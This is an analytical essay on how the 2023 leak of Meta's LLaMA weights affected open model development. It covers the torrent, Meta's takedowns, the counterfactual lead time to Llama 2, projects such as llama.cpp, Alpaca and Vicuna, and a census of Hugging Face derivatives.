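# What the LLaMA and Miqu weight leaks did to the pace of open model development

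## The LLaMA leak and how its effect could be measured

LLaMA is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one word fragment (or "token") at a time. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered copies to researchers who applied for them. A week later, a user of the web forum 4chan posted the whole set for anyone to download. Variants of LLaMA soon multiplied, along with programs for running them. Some of this would have happened without the leak, but it is hard to work out which part, and how much later the rest would have come. In January 2024, a model by the French company Mistral appeared online under the name Miqu without the company's permission, providing a second case to compare with the first.

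### What it means to have the weights

A language model is a fairly short program plus a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over a trillion tokens or more. Nearly all the money spent on a model goes into producing its weights. Model names usually include the number of weights, also called parameters, so LLaMA-7B has about seven billion.

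LLaMA was a base model, meaning that it was trained on general text and had learned to continue a passage but little else. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may write more questions. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* compared LLaMA to an unfurnished apartment block with power and plumbing but no floors or doors. Fine-tuning makes a base model more useful by briefly continuing its training on a small set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. This takes a tiny fraction of the original computation, but it requires the model's weights. A model made from another model's weights is called a derivative.

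Size was the other obstacle. At 16-bit precision each weight takes two bytes, so LLaMA-13B fills about 26 gigabytes, more than most home graphics cards could hold. Quantization shrinks the file by storing the weights with less precision. At 4 bits a weight can take only 16 values, and the program keeps a scaling factor for each small block of weights so that those values cover the right range. The file ends up somewhat more than a quarter as large, and the output gets a little worse. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) put the quantized 13B model at just under 8 gigabytes. He had it running on his laptop eight days after the leak, though he had expected to wait a few more years for anything like it.

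Outsiders cannot do these things to a model that stays on a company's servers. In early 2023 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let the public reach their newest models only through consumer products or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another), as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* pointed out. This lets the company filter requests, change the model or close a user's account. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* gives OpenAI's filters against violent and sexual content as an example. Someone who has the weights is free of these controls, and the company cannot take the file back. Willison worried about losing the controls, though he already thought them weak. The same freedom could also speed up development, because outsiders could try modifications that the owner had not thought of or would not have allowed.

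### What Meta released, and on what terms

Meta released a paper and the code for running the models to everyone, but the weights only to people it approved. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the architecture, the training settings and the mixture of training data. All the data was publicly available: 67% came from CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages, 15% from C4, a differently filtered cut of the same archive, and the rest from code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A well-equipped laboratory could attempt to reproduce the models from this description, and the paper shows roughly what that would take.

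| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training time (GPU-hours) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 82,432 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 135,168 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 530,432 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 1,022,362 | 63.4 |

A GPU-hour here means one hour on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects on which random guessing scores about 25%. In Touvron and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%, below the 13B LLaMA. The base models that anyone could already download did much worse. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 33.6%, and the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an earlier Meta model, scored 26.1%. Google's Flan-T5-XXL, which was also public but had been fine-tuned on instructions, reached 55.1%. No freely available base model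 in the comparison came close to the larger LLaMAs, which is why access to these particular files mattered.

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta said it would grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Its *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* prohibited commercial and production use. Licensees could make derivatives "solely for your non-commercial research purposes" but could not pass the license on.

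It is less clear how selective Meta was in practice. The Decoder reported that the company had granted access without much questioning, but it based this on Reddit comments, which are weak evidence. The question is important because if Meta approved applicants freely, the leak would have added less. Two US senators later asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, in a letter that Senator Hawley's office published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

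### The leak and Meta's response

The 4chan post of 3 March pointed to a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a large file with one another, so no single server holds the only copy. Soon afterwards, someone opened a pull request (a public proposal to change a project's files) on Meta's LLaMA repository to add a link to the unofficial download. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful model of its type to have reached the public so far.

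The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched. Other researchers who had downloaded the leaked version also called it legitimate. Approved researchers and anonymous downloaders had the same weights, so nobody can tell from a finished derivative whether its maker got them from Meta or from the leak.

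Meta did not deny the leak but would not discuss its origin. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*.

Within days, Meta was asking hosting sites to remove uploads of the weights as an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", and Clement Delangue, head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, warned users against posting them. On 20 March, an agent acting for Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a formal copyright complaint, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023). GitHub acted against 403 repositories, consisting of the original and users' copies of it.

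That figure is a poor measure of how far LLaMA had spread. The agent had reviewed a sample of the copies and believed that "all or most" of them infringed. The original repository held a script for downloading the weights, not a project that used them. The complaint also could not remove the torrent or the files already on people's disks, and by then the weights had been circulating for 17 days.

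### The world without the leak

Any claim that the leak sped things up depends on a comparison with a world where it did not happen, and there is more than one such world. In the simplest, Meta publishes the same paper and approves the same applicants, but the 4chan user keeps the files private. Somebody else might then have posted them a week or a month later. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal called the leak predictable, and that seems right, since the same files were going out to applicants around the world. If another leak would have followed that soon, this one gained people a few weeks at most. The leak's effect is largest in comparison with a world where the weights stayed restricted to approved applicants until some developer published equally good ones with permission.

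The second comparison can be measured by the lead time, *L*, which is the number of days between the leak and the first authorized release that could do the same job. Suppose a project needs weights of LLaMA's quality and takes *b* days to build. It can be ready *b* days after the leak if its maker uses the leaked weights, or *L* + *b* days after if the maker has to wait for the authorized release. The difference is *L*, however long the project takes to build. If the substitute is Llama 2, which Meta published for download on 18 July 2023, *L* is 137 days. *L* is shorter if an earlier model from another developer would have served. For a maker who already had the files from Meta, the leak saved no time in getting them.

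Much writing about the period skips this arithmetic because it treats "the release of LLaMA" as one event, although the published paper, the gated access and the leak each made different things possible. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) correctly lists the leak as a separate step in its chronology, but elsewhere it says only that the market "became flooded with variants" after Meta's release.

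The paper described how to train the models. At three dollars an hour for an A100, which fits the "few dollars" that The Verge quoted for cloud rental, the training times in the paper's table come to about $250,000 for the 7B model and $3.1 million for the 65B, excluding failed runs and staff. A group with 64 A100s could have retrained the 7B model in under eight weeks if it matched Meta's efficiency. That would have been a modest project for a funded company, though a serious one for a university. So even if no weights had circulated, the paper limited how long the smallest LLaMA would have stayed out of reach.

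Gated access gave the model files to people who could do a lot with them. The license let them fine-tune for research, and nothing stopped them from describing their methods in public. Within weeks of LLaMA's announcement, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a LLaMA that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They withheld its weights while they talked to Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The article also describes a chatbot that people prompted into hate speech. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, made it from a copy of LLaMA-13B that he said he had downloaded legitimately. His case is a better warning against guessing which models came from the leak, because the torrent appeared on 4chan and his chatbot looks like a typical product of it.

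The leak gave LLaMA to hobbyists with no institution to put on an application form, people whom Meta had turned down or not yet answered, and the many users who make it worthwhile for a programmer to improve a free tool. But someone who downloaded the torrent had no license from Meta, and even a license would not have covered a commercial product. A company that wanted to sell something built on LLaMA was therefore in about the same legal position as it had been on 2 March. For this reason, Willison expected that unless Meta relaxed the terms, LLaMA would end up as a proof of concept and a fully open model would take its place.

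All of this concerns the direct effect of people building things with the leaked files. The leak may also have had an indirect effect, by making companies more or less willing to release models. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring a developer's terms would "make it harder for people to release things". The senators added to the pressure against release when they asked in their letter whether Meta had changed its policies on sharing models. But a company that sees outsiders improve its model for free may decide to let them do it legally.

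Some of what followed the leak, including a successor to LLaMA, was already planned. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on the day LLaMA was announced that the company was "committed to this open model of research" (Fortune, 2023), and Touvron and colleagues had written that they planned to release larger models trained on more data. The terms of access were still unclear, since "release" in that paper could have meant that people would again have to apply.

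The indirect effect also affects the measurement of the direct one. Counting 137 days to Llama 2 assumes that Meta would have released it on the same day and under the same terms without the leak. The delay without the leak would have been longer than 137 days if the leak led Meta to publish sooner, and shorter if it made Meta more cautious.

Economists sometimes get around problems like these with a natural experiment, an event that nobody arranged for research but that affects some people and not others who are otherwise alike. The LLaMA leak is a poor natural experiment because the torrent was open to everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group. Approved researchers cannot serve as a comparison group because they had the same files and could use the tools that others wrote for them. Other open models, such as OPT, are also unsuitable for comparison. Developers who moved from OPT to LLaMA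 reduced activity on one while increasing it on the other, which exaggerates the gap between the two, while any technique developed on LLaMA that then helped the older models narrows it.

The wider boom in generative AI makes it hard to isolate the leak's effect by comparing the months before and after it. Willison traced the surge of interest to the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and saw ChatGPT push it "into over-drive" that November. Almost any count of AI projects was therefore likely to be higher in the spring of 2023 than in the previous autumn, even without the leak. A narrower window doesn't solve the problem. Björkegren, who studied how bond yields moved within 15 trading days of 47 model releases, notes that a causal reading requires release dates to be unrelated to other influences on yields. The leak's date fails a similar test badly because it depended on the announcement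 only five working days earlier, and a window of that width would include the leak, the announcement and the paper. Records of individual projects are more detailed, at least where the developers said when they started and where their weights came from.

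## What was built on LLaMA in 2023, and which of it needed the leak

Few of the developers who built on LLaMA in the spring and summer of 2023 said where they got their copy. The table lists the best-known projects and what is known about their makers' access. "Eligible" means that the makers worked at a university or an industrial laboratory, the kinds of applicant Meta said it would consider. Eligible makers may not have had Meta's approval, and some may have used the torrent because it was quicker.

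| Project | Date (2023) | Makers | How the makers got LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 10 March | Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia | Unknown; he said he had applied |
| Alpaca | 13 March | Stanford | From Meta |
| alpaca-lora | 13 March | Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate | First copy unknown; his code soon used an unauthorized repost |
| Vicuna | 30 March | A team from five universities | Unknown; eligible |
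| Koala | 3 April | UC Berkeley | Unknown; eligible |
| LLaVA | 17 April | Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft and Columbia | Unknown; eligible |
| WizardLM | 24 April | Microsoft and Peking University | Unknown; eligible |
| QLoRA and Guanaco | 23 May | University of Washington | Unknown; eligible |
| SuperHOT | June | "kaiokendev", a hobbyist | Unknown; probably the leak |
| NTK-aware scaling | Late June | "bloc97", a Reddit user | Unknown; probably the leak |

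Only Alpaca's makers are known to have had approved access. The makers of Vicuna, Koala, LLaVA, WizardLM and Guanaco could probably have gotten it. The two hobbyists probably depended on the leak, as did most people who ran any of these models at home. It is uncertain whether Gerganov and Wang had approved access, but many of their users plainly relied on unauthorized copies.

### Running LLaMA on a laptop

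Willison used Gerganov's llama.cpp to run LLaMA on his laptop. Meta's own code required Nvidia hardware, as Willison (2026) recalled in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*. Gerganov rewrote the calculations in C and C++ so that an ordinary processor could do them, with the weights quantized to 4 bits.

He had most of the parts before LLaMA existed. He told The Changelog, a software podcast, that he had already written ggml, a library for this kind of arithmetic, and had added 4-bit quantization to it while working on a speech recognition program. He also had working code for GPT-J, an older language model whose weights anyone could download. When LLaMA came out, he calculated that even the 65B version would need only about 40 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits, which a well-equipped MacBook has. LLaMA's design differed only slightly from GPT-J's, so he adapted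 the GPT-J code one Friday evening after work.

The leak therefore had little to do with the programming. LLaMA added a model that people wanted to run. Gerganov had already seen how much that mattered. In September 2022 he posted a similar program for GPT-2, a much weaker model from OpenAI, and hardly anyone was interested. A day or two later, OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, its speech recognition model. Gerganov reused most of his GPT-2 code to run it, and this time he attracted users and contributors. The comparison with LLaMA is imperfect, since ChatGPT had made language models far more popular by March 2023. But Whisper was an authorized release, so good weights published with permission could attract the same kind of volunteer effort.

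It is unclear how Gerganov got LLaMA. When the podcast's hosts asked whether he had agreed to Meta's terms, he replied, "I submitted a form, but…", and they laughed. He said he had read the terms and was not distributing the model. He may have applied and then found the files elsewhere, but he didn't say so.

It is easier to judge whether his users needed the leak. The program came without weights, so each of them had to find a copy. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* lists what happened over the next few days. Artem Andreenko got the 7B model working on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. Another developer released Dalai, which reduced the setup to a couple of commands. Anish Thite ran LLaMA on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later it was running on an older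 Pixel at one second per token. Some of these people may have had Meta's approval, but an application form would still have excluded many of the casual users that programs like Dalai were written for.

### Alpaca, and a copy within a day

According to *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a university group that wanted to make a ChatGPT-like model lacked a strong base model and a large set of instructions with good answers. LLaMA supplied the base model. To get the instructions and answers, Taori and colleagues started with 175 human-written examples and used text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI sold through its API, to generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the generated examples took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

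Stanford's Alpaca appeared ten days after the leak, but its makers did not need the torrent because Meta had given Stanford the weights. VentureBeat named Alpaca as an example of the access Meta granted case by case.

Stanford published the 52,000 examples and its training recipe while it waited for Meta's guidance on releasing the weights. Taori and colleagues argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the weights would add little risk because the recipe was so simple. That was true for people who already had LLaMA, and the leak made it true for nearly everyone else, as an outsider demonstrated almost immediately.

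The outsider was Eric J. Wang, who held two Stanford degrees, according to The Stanford Daily. His project, alpaca-lora, repeated Stanford's training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method Microsoft researchers published in 2021. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, which takes several times as much memory as running it. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them.

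LoRA's saving comes from building each correction out of two small matrices. The weights of LLaMA-7B are stored in large tables, or matrices, many of which have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A matrix *W* of that size holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a correction the same size as *W*, but LoRA trains and stores only *B* and *A*. If *r* is 8, they hold 65,536 numbers together, 256 times fewer than *W*. Correcting two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers takes about 4.2 million numbers, which fit in 8 megabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with about 13 gigabytes for LLaMA-7B itself.

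Wang reported in *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) that his training ran within five hours on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. He published the resulting add-on without LLaMA, so users had to supply the model themselves.

In an early version of his instructions, Wang told users to have the LLaMA weights on hand, but he changed this within a day. On the afternoon of 13 March, he changed the script for running the model and labelled the change "decapoda", as the file list of *Alpaca-LoRA* shows. By that night, the instructions in *Alpaca (Low-Rank Edition)* (2023) said the script would read LLaMA-7B from a Hugging Face account called decapoda-research. The account's owner had uploaded the model on 5 March, two days after the torrent appeared, according to a copied history in Hugging Face's *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (2023).

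The owner may have been an approved researcher, but even if so, the upload was unauthorized because Meta's license did not let anyone pass the files on. The upload meant users no longer had to apply to Meta or even find the torrent. While Stanford was still withholding Alpaca's weights, a close substitute was already available to anyone who could run a short script.

### Publishing the difference from LLaMA

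LMSYS, a group of students and professors, needed another way to share Vicuna because they had adjusted all of LLaMA's weights. Their *Vicuna* (2023) describes fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a site called ShareGPT. They started from Stanford's training code, changed it to handle conversations with several turns, and used two memory-saving techniques to raise the maximum length of training text from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Training took a day on eight A100s. They cut the cost from about $1,000 to $300 by renting cheap cloud machines that the provider could reclaim at any time, and restarting automatically when that happened.

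When LMSYS announced that Vicuna's weights were public, it released them as a delta, a file of their differences from LLaMA's. Each number in the delta is a Vicuna weight minus the LLaMA weight in the same position. If the LLaMA weight is 0.031 and the Vicuna weight is 0.034, the delta has 0.003. The file has as many numbers as the model and takes up about 26 gigabytes, but it cannot produce sensible text by itself. A user who has LLaMA's weights can add the delta to them to get Vicuna.

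LMSYS therefore told users to get the original LLaMA weights first. A script then downloaded the delta and added it to those weights, which took about 60 gigabytes of memory for the 13B model. Stanford eventually published Alpaca's weights as a delta too, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

This arrangement let a university share its work without distributing Meta's files. If LLaMA's weights had stayed with approved researchers, only they could have completed Vicuna. The leak gave everyone else those weights, and anyone who did the addition could post the finished model so that others didn't have to repeat the step.

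LoRA add-ons worked the same way with less effort. One maker's instructions, on a page where Hugging Face's *Librarian Bot* proposed an automatic label, are a few lines of code that fetch LLaMA-7B from the decapoda-research account, then fetch and apply the add-on. The code doesn't check whether the user has a license. Another repost, Hugging Face's *llama 7b*, did ask visitors to download it only if Meta had approved them and they had lost their copy or had trouble converting it, but it relied on their honesty.

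So the leak probably mattered more to users than to makers. Stanford could have trained Alpaca without it, and Berkeley could probably have trained Vicuna, but far fewer people could have run either model on their own machines. The public could still have tried both through online demonstrations, but a demonstration doesn't let people fine-tune a model, compress it or build it into another program.

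The two groups overlap, because some users became makers. Gerganov told The Changelog that contributors had roughly tripled the speed of part of his speech program on Apple hardware, using a technique he had decided not to spend time learning. He hoped for similar help with llama.cpp, which would have had fewer such volunteers if all its users had needed to be approved researchers.

### The other laboratory models

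The remaining university and company work on LLaMA was varied, and little of it required the leak. Berkeley's Koala was another dialogue model, built at the same time as Vicuna by a separate group at the university. An internal Google memo from that spring put Koala's training cost at $100 and described its data as freely available. Koala's makers asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's, which is a better check than having another model grade them.

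LLaVA enabled Vicuna to answer questions about images. It used CLIP, a public OpenAI model that turns an image into lists of numbers, and trained a connecting layer to convert those numbers into the form in which Vicuna represents words. It then fine-tuned the connecting layer and Vicuna together on about 158,000 examples that GPT-4 had written from captions and other descriptions of the images. The two stages took roughly 14 hours on eight A100s. LLaVA directly required only Vicuna, which a group with approved access to LLaMA could assemble from the published delta.

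WizardLM introduced a way to produce training data. It used a ChatGPT model to rewrite simple instructions into harder or more unusual ones over several rounds, then fine-tuned LLaMA on the results. The method needs some base model to train, but nothing about it is specific to LLaMA.

QLoRA reduced the memory needed to fine-tune large models. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, but the original model, which stays fixed, still has to fit in memory. QLoRA stores the fixed model at 4 bits and trains the added weights at higher precision. During training, it briefly converts each block of compressed weights back to 16 bits to calculate how the added weights should change, then discards the conversion. Fine-tuning a 65B model this way took less than 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with more than 780 for ordinary fine-tuning. The Guanaco chatbots, trained to demonstrate the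 method, included a version of LLaMA-65B that took 24 hours to train on a single professional graphics card.

All four teams worked at institutions that could apply to Meta for the weights. If Meta turned them down or kept them waiting, they could have used the torrent, which would have saved them the wait for approval or for a good authorized substitute. Other open efforts to make chat models already existed. Taori and colleagues pointed to OpenChatKit, Open Assistant and Carper AI, and Open Assistant soon applied its data to Pythia-12B, a freely downloadable model, as well as to LLaMA.

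LLaMA was still the better base, which is presumably why these teams chose it. Results on a weak model would have been less impressive, and LLaVA's or Guanaco's might have been too poor to attract imitators. The teams' choice was due more to the quality of Meta's training than to the 4chan post.

### The hobbyists' longer context

SuperHOT and NTK-aware scaling are the inventions most likely to have needed the leak, because both came from pseudonymous developers with no apparent institutional affiliation. Both addressed LLaMA's limit of 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words, beyond which its output became incoherent.

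The reason is how LLaMA keeps track of word order. It arranges the numbers that represent each token in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a token at position *m*, pair *i* turns through *m* × 10,000^(−2*i*/*d*), where *d* is 128 in LLaMA. The first pair (*i* = 0) turns quickly and separates neighbouring tokens. The last pair turns too slowly to complete a circle within 2,048 tokens. Past that point, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training.

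In SuperHOT, kaiokendev squeezed the positions together. Dividing every *m* by four fits 8,192 tokens into the range that 2,048 used to cover, so all the angles stay within the range the model was trained on. This makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, but the model adjusted after a short round of LoRA training.

A week or so later, bloc97 proposed changing the 10,000 in the formula instead. Extending the length by a factor *a* means multiplying that number by *a*^(*d*/(*d*−2)), which for a factor of four gives about 40,900. The first pair then turns at the same speed as before, which keeps neighbouring positions distinct. The last pair turns four times more slowly, which keeps its angles within the range seen in training, and the pairs in between slow by intermediate amounts. This worked fairly well without further training, so anyone could apply it by editing a line of code.

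Even these methods depended less on the leak than it seems. On 27 June, within days of SuperHOT, researchers at Meta published the same squeezing method and acknowledged kaiokendev's post as concurrent work. They already had the weights, so the method would have appeared at about the same time without the leak. Nobody published a concurrent equivalent of bloc97's formula, although it built on the squeezing idea. A hobbyist could have tested the formula on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which anyone could download and which also rotated pairs of numbers to mark position. But it is less likely that anyone would have bothered, or that thousands of people would have tried the result within a week.

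### How strict Meta was

Meta meant to restrict access to LLaMA. Joelle Pineau, its vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that many people would have been happy with an open release, but she did not think this was "the responsible thing to do today."

Applicants' accounts suggest the check was fairly loose. One applicant reported on a web forum entering "None" in a required field for previous publications and still receiving the weights very quickly. This fits the Reddit comments that The Decoder relied on. Gerganov's unfinished sentence hints at a worse experience. These are only a few anecdotes, and people who got the files easily may have been more likely to say so than people who never heard back.

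Meta (2023) gave the only official number when it announced Llama 2, saying that researchers had made more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. It did not say how many it granted. The requests averaged about 700 a day over the 144 days between the LLaMA and Llama 2 announcements. Reading each one for two minutes would have taken more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Meta could have assigned several people to the task or rejected most applicants automatically, but it seems unlikely that it carefully reviewed every request.

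If Meta granted even a tenth of the requests, some 10,000 people had the weights legally. That would have been enough to produce the university models and to make a leak hard to avoid. Demand for permission was also high in a period when anyone could download the files without it, since a license was worth having for a university or a company. However, Meta did not say how many of the requests came after the leak.

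OPT-175B is a useful comparison because Meta had offered it in much the same way as LLaMA. Meta released the OPT models in May 2022, publishing most of the smaller versions for anyone to download and giving the largest, OPT-175B, to researchers on request. It still had not leaked ten months later, when LLaMA leaked within a week of its release. It is unclear whether anyone posted OPT-175B after that, when few people would have noticed.

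There was much less reason to leak OPT-175B. The model takes up 350 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and would need about 90 even at 4 bits, far more memory than a home computer had. People who wanted to experiment with the design could use the smaller public versions. OPT also performed poorly for its size, as the exam scores in Touvron and colleagues' comparison suggest. LLaMA-13B, by contrast, was competitive with GPT-3 and fitted on a laptop after quantization. Both models were released through an application form, but only LLaMA, which many more people could run, leaked almost at once. That makes it hard to believe that LLaMA could have stayed with approved researchers until July.

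### The Google memo

The boldest claim made at the time for the leak's importance came from inside Google. On 4 May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published an internal memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They said that they had verified its authenticity, that it represented one employee's opinion, and that they disagreed with it. The employee argued that Google and OpenAI were losing to open models, which were improving faster and cost far less to adapt. In the employee's account, this began when LLaMA leaked and people outside the large companies got "their first really capable foundation model", and a "tremendous outpouring of innovation" followed.

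The memo's timeline, which runs from LLaMA's announcement to mid-April, gets some dates wrong. It dates Vicuna to 19 March, but the makers announced the model on 30 March. The entry for 25 March also lists Vicuna among the models that a company called Nomic had gathered in one place, five days before Vicuna's announcement. The memo dates Gerganov's 4-bit version for the MacBook to 18 March, eight days after he released it. This error reverses cause and effect. According to the memo, Andreenko's Raspberry Pi run on 12 March set the stage for work on shrinking the model, but Andreenko was running llama.cpp with weights that Gerganov's quantization had already shrunk.

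These problems make the sequence less reliable as evidence of what caused what, but they don't ruin the argument, since the developments were real and did follow one another closely. The author also wrote that the best open models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT, but later tests of imitation models did not support that claim.

The memo's author compared LLaMA with the image model Stable Diffusion and attributed the wave of activity around each to the same three things: cheap fine-tuning through LoRA, an advance in how to train good models at a manageable size, and public access to a good enough model. LoRA predated LLaMA by nearly two years. For language models, the training advance was DeepMind's 2022 work on Chinchilla, which showed that developers should train smaller models on more text. The leak provided only the access. Stable Diffusion's owner had released its model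 deliberately, so the comparison suggests that an authorized release could have set off the same activity.

The author also explained why individuals could move first. Companies had to respect Meta's license, but Meta could hardly sue everyone who was experimenting at home. According to the memo, this advantage would shrink as properly open models improved, but in the meantime individuals "don't have to wait". That is a claim about a head start, which is more modest than the memo's headline. The author also gave a legal opinion, as one employee, that people could share LoRA add-ons free of Meta's license because they were separate from the original weights. Meta's license restricted derivatives to non-commercial research, and it is not obvious that storing a derivative in two pieces avoids that restriction.

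The timeline also suggests that not everything depended on the leak. Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala came from universities. On 28 March, 25 days after the leak, the chip company Cerebras released models it had trained from scratch, and the memo's author wrote that this meant outsiders were "no longer dependent on LLaMA". That goes too far, since an independent model is a substitute only if it is about as good, but the claim is still hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo.

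The projects built on each other. Alpaca-lora used Stanford's data, Vicuna used Stanford's code, and LLaVA then used Vicuna. But an early start does not necessarily save more time with each step. If a whole chain of projects waits for one set of weights, every project in it is late by the length of that wait. The gain could grow only if the early start also brought in people or money that a later one would have missed, which is possible given how rapidly llama.cpp grew.

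### What outlived LLaMA

The chatbots Alpaca, Koala and Guanaco mattered as demonstrations, but newer models soon replaced them. Several of the methods survived because they work with other weights. LoRA and QLoRA became common ways to fine-tune models on limited hardware. LLaVA's approach of connecting an image model to a language model spread widely. LMSYS turned its rough test of Vicuna into a formal study of using one language model to grade another. Bloc97 later co-wrote YaRN, a refined version of the context formula that developers such as DeepSeek adopted.

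Llama.cpp has had the most lasting influence, and it offers the clearest estimate of how much time the leak could have saved. Gerganov adapted his existing library, quantization and GPT-J code in one evening, and he would presumably have needed about as long with an authorized model of LLaMA's quality. The leak therefore brought his program forward by at most the time until such a model was released, which is 137 days if that model is Llama 2. Volunteers improved the program during those months. Since the smaller Llama 2 models had nearly the same design as their predecessors, people could run them at home almost as soon as Meta released them.

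Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026 and released version 1.0.0 of llama.cpp on 13 November. By then the program supported more than 150 variants of model design, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026). Nvidia, AMD, Intel and three other chip companies provide hardware support. Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, three popular programs for running models at home, all use llama.cpp's engine, according to Sun's *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (2026). In 2026, the official llama.cpp website suggested four families of models to newcomers: two from Google, one from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. All three companies released the weights themselves, and Meta's models are not on the list.

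## How many derivative models were made, before and after Llama 2

Developers uploaded most LLaMA derivatives to Hugging Face with little or no description, so the only practical way to study them is to count them. Two researchers happened to take a census of the site on the day Meta released Llama 2, when almost all of these derivatives were still based on the first LLaMA. Later counts show how the numbers grew once Meta released its weights to the public, and how quickly developers then moved on to other companies' models.

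### The census of 18 July 2023

Gao and Gao (2023), in *On the Origin of LLMs*, collected the names of the 15,821 models labeled "Text Generation" on Hugging Face. To sort the models into families without examining the models themselves, they split each name into fragments of two to eight characters and grouped names that shared distinctive fragments. Their most useful result for judging the leak's effect is a list of the most common words in the names.

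| Word in the name | Names | Share of the census | What it usually refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2 | 1,597 | 10.1% | GPT-2, from OpenAI |
| llama | 475 | 3.0% | LLaMA, or an independent copy of its design |
| pythia | 381 | 2.4% | Pythia, from EleutherAI |
| opt | 252 | 1.6% | OPT, from Meta |
| vicuna | 238 | 1.5% | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
| bloom | 215 | 1.4% | BLOOM, from an international research project |
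| alpaca | 190 | 1.2% | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
| falcon | 168 | 1.1% | Falcon, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi |
| superhot | 143 | 0.9% | LLaMA with a longer context |
| mpt | 118 | 0.7% | MPT, from the American company MosaicML |
| wizardlm | 83 | 0.5% | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
| guanaco | 64 | 0.4% | Fine-tuned LLaMA |

The 475 names with "llama" are 3.0% of the 15,821, but this share understates LLaMA's presence four and a half months after the leak because many of its descendants did not have "llama" in their names. The list also seems to count only whole words, since "finetunedgpt2" has its own entry, so the 475 would exclude run-together names such as "chatllama".

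Adding up the counts for related words, by contrast, overcounts the uploads, because one called vicuna-13b-superhot-8k-gptq would count under both "vicuna" and "superhot". The counts for the six LLaMA-related words in the table add up to 1,193, but they could represent anywhere from 475 to 1,193 different uploads. Many of those were not new models either. "gptq", the name of a quantization method for graphics cards, appears in 393 names, and "ggml", the format that llama.cpp then used, appears in 57. An upload of this kind is usually somebody else's model in a smaller file.

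Some of the 475 models did not use Meta's weights. Berkeley researchers, for example, trained OpenLLaMA from scratch on public data, following Meta's published description. Even a perfect count of LLaMA's descendants would include work by people whom Meta had approved to use the weights. The share of models that depended on the leak could therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

The sizes in model names offer a rough check. The LLaMA models were labelled 7B, 13B, 30B or 33B, and 65B. The labels from 13B upwards appear 1,138 times, but some of these are other models, such as the 13B and 30B versions of OPT. "7b" appears another 889 times, but Falcon and MPT also came in that size. Since a name seldom contains two sizes, the five labels together account for 2,027 names, or 13% of the census. This isn't an upper limit, because many names don't state a size. Gao and Gao found one in only 4,560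 names, and their search pattern could also have matched the "4b" in "4bit". A reasonable guess is that LLaMA had between one and two thousand descendants on the site, including compressed copies.

These totals favour models that have been around longer. LLaMA had been circulating for 137 days, so about 3.5 uploads a day had "llama" in the name. If the six related words were all in the names of different uploads, the rate was nearly nine a day. Falcon, which like Whisper attracted volunteers without a leak, had been out for less than eight weeks, and the 168 uploads named after it work out at about three a day.

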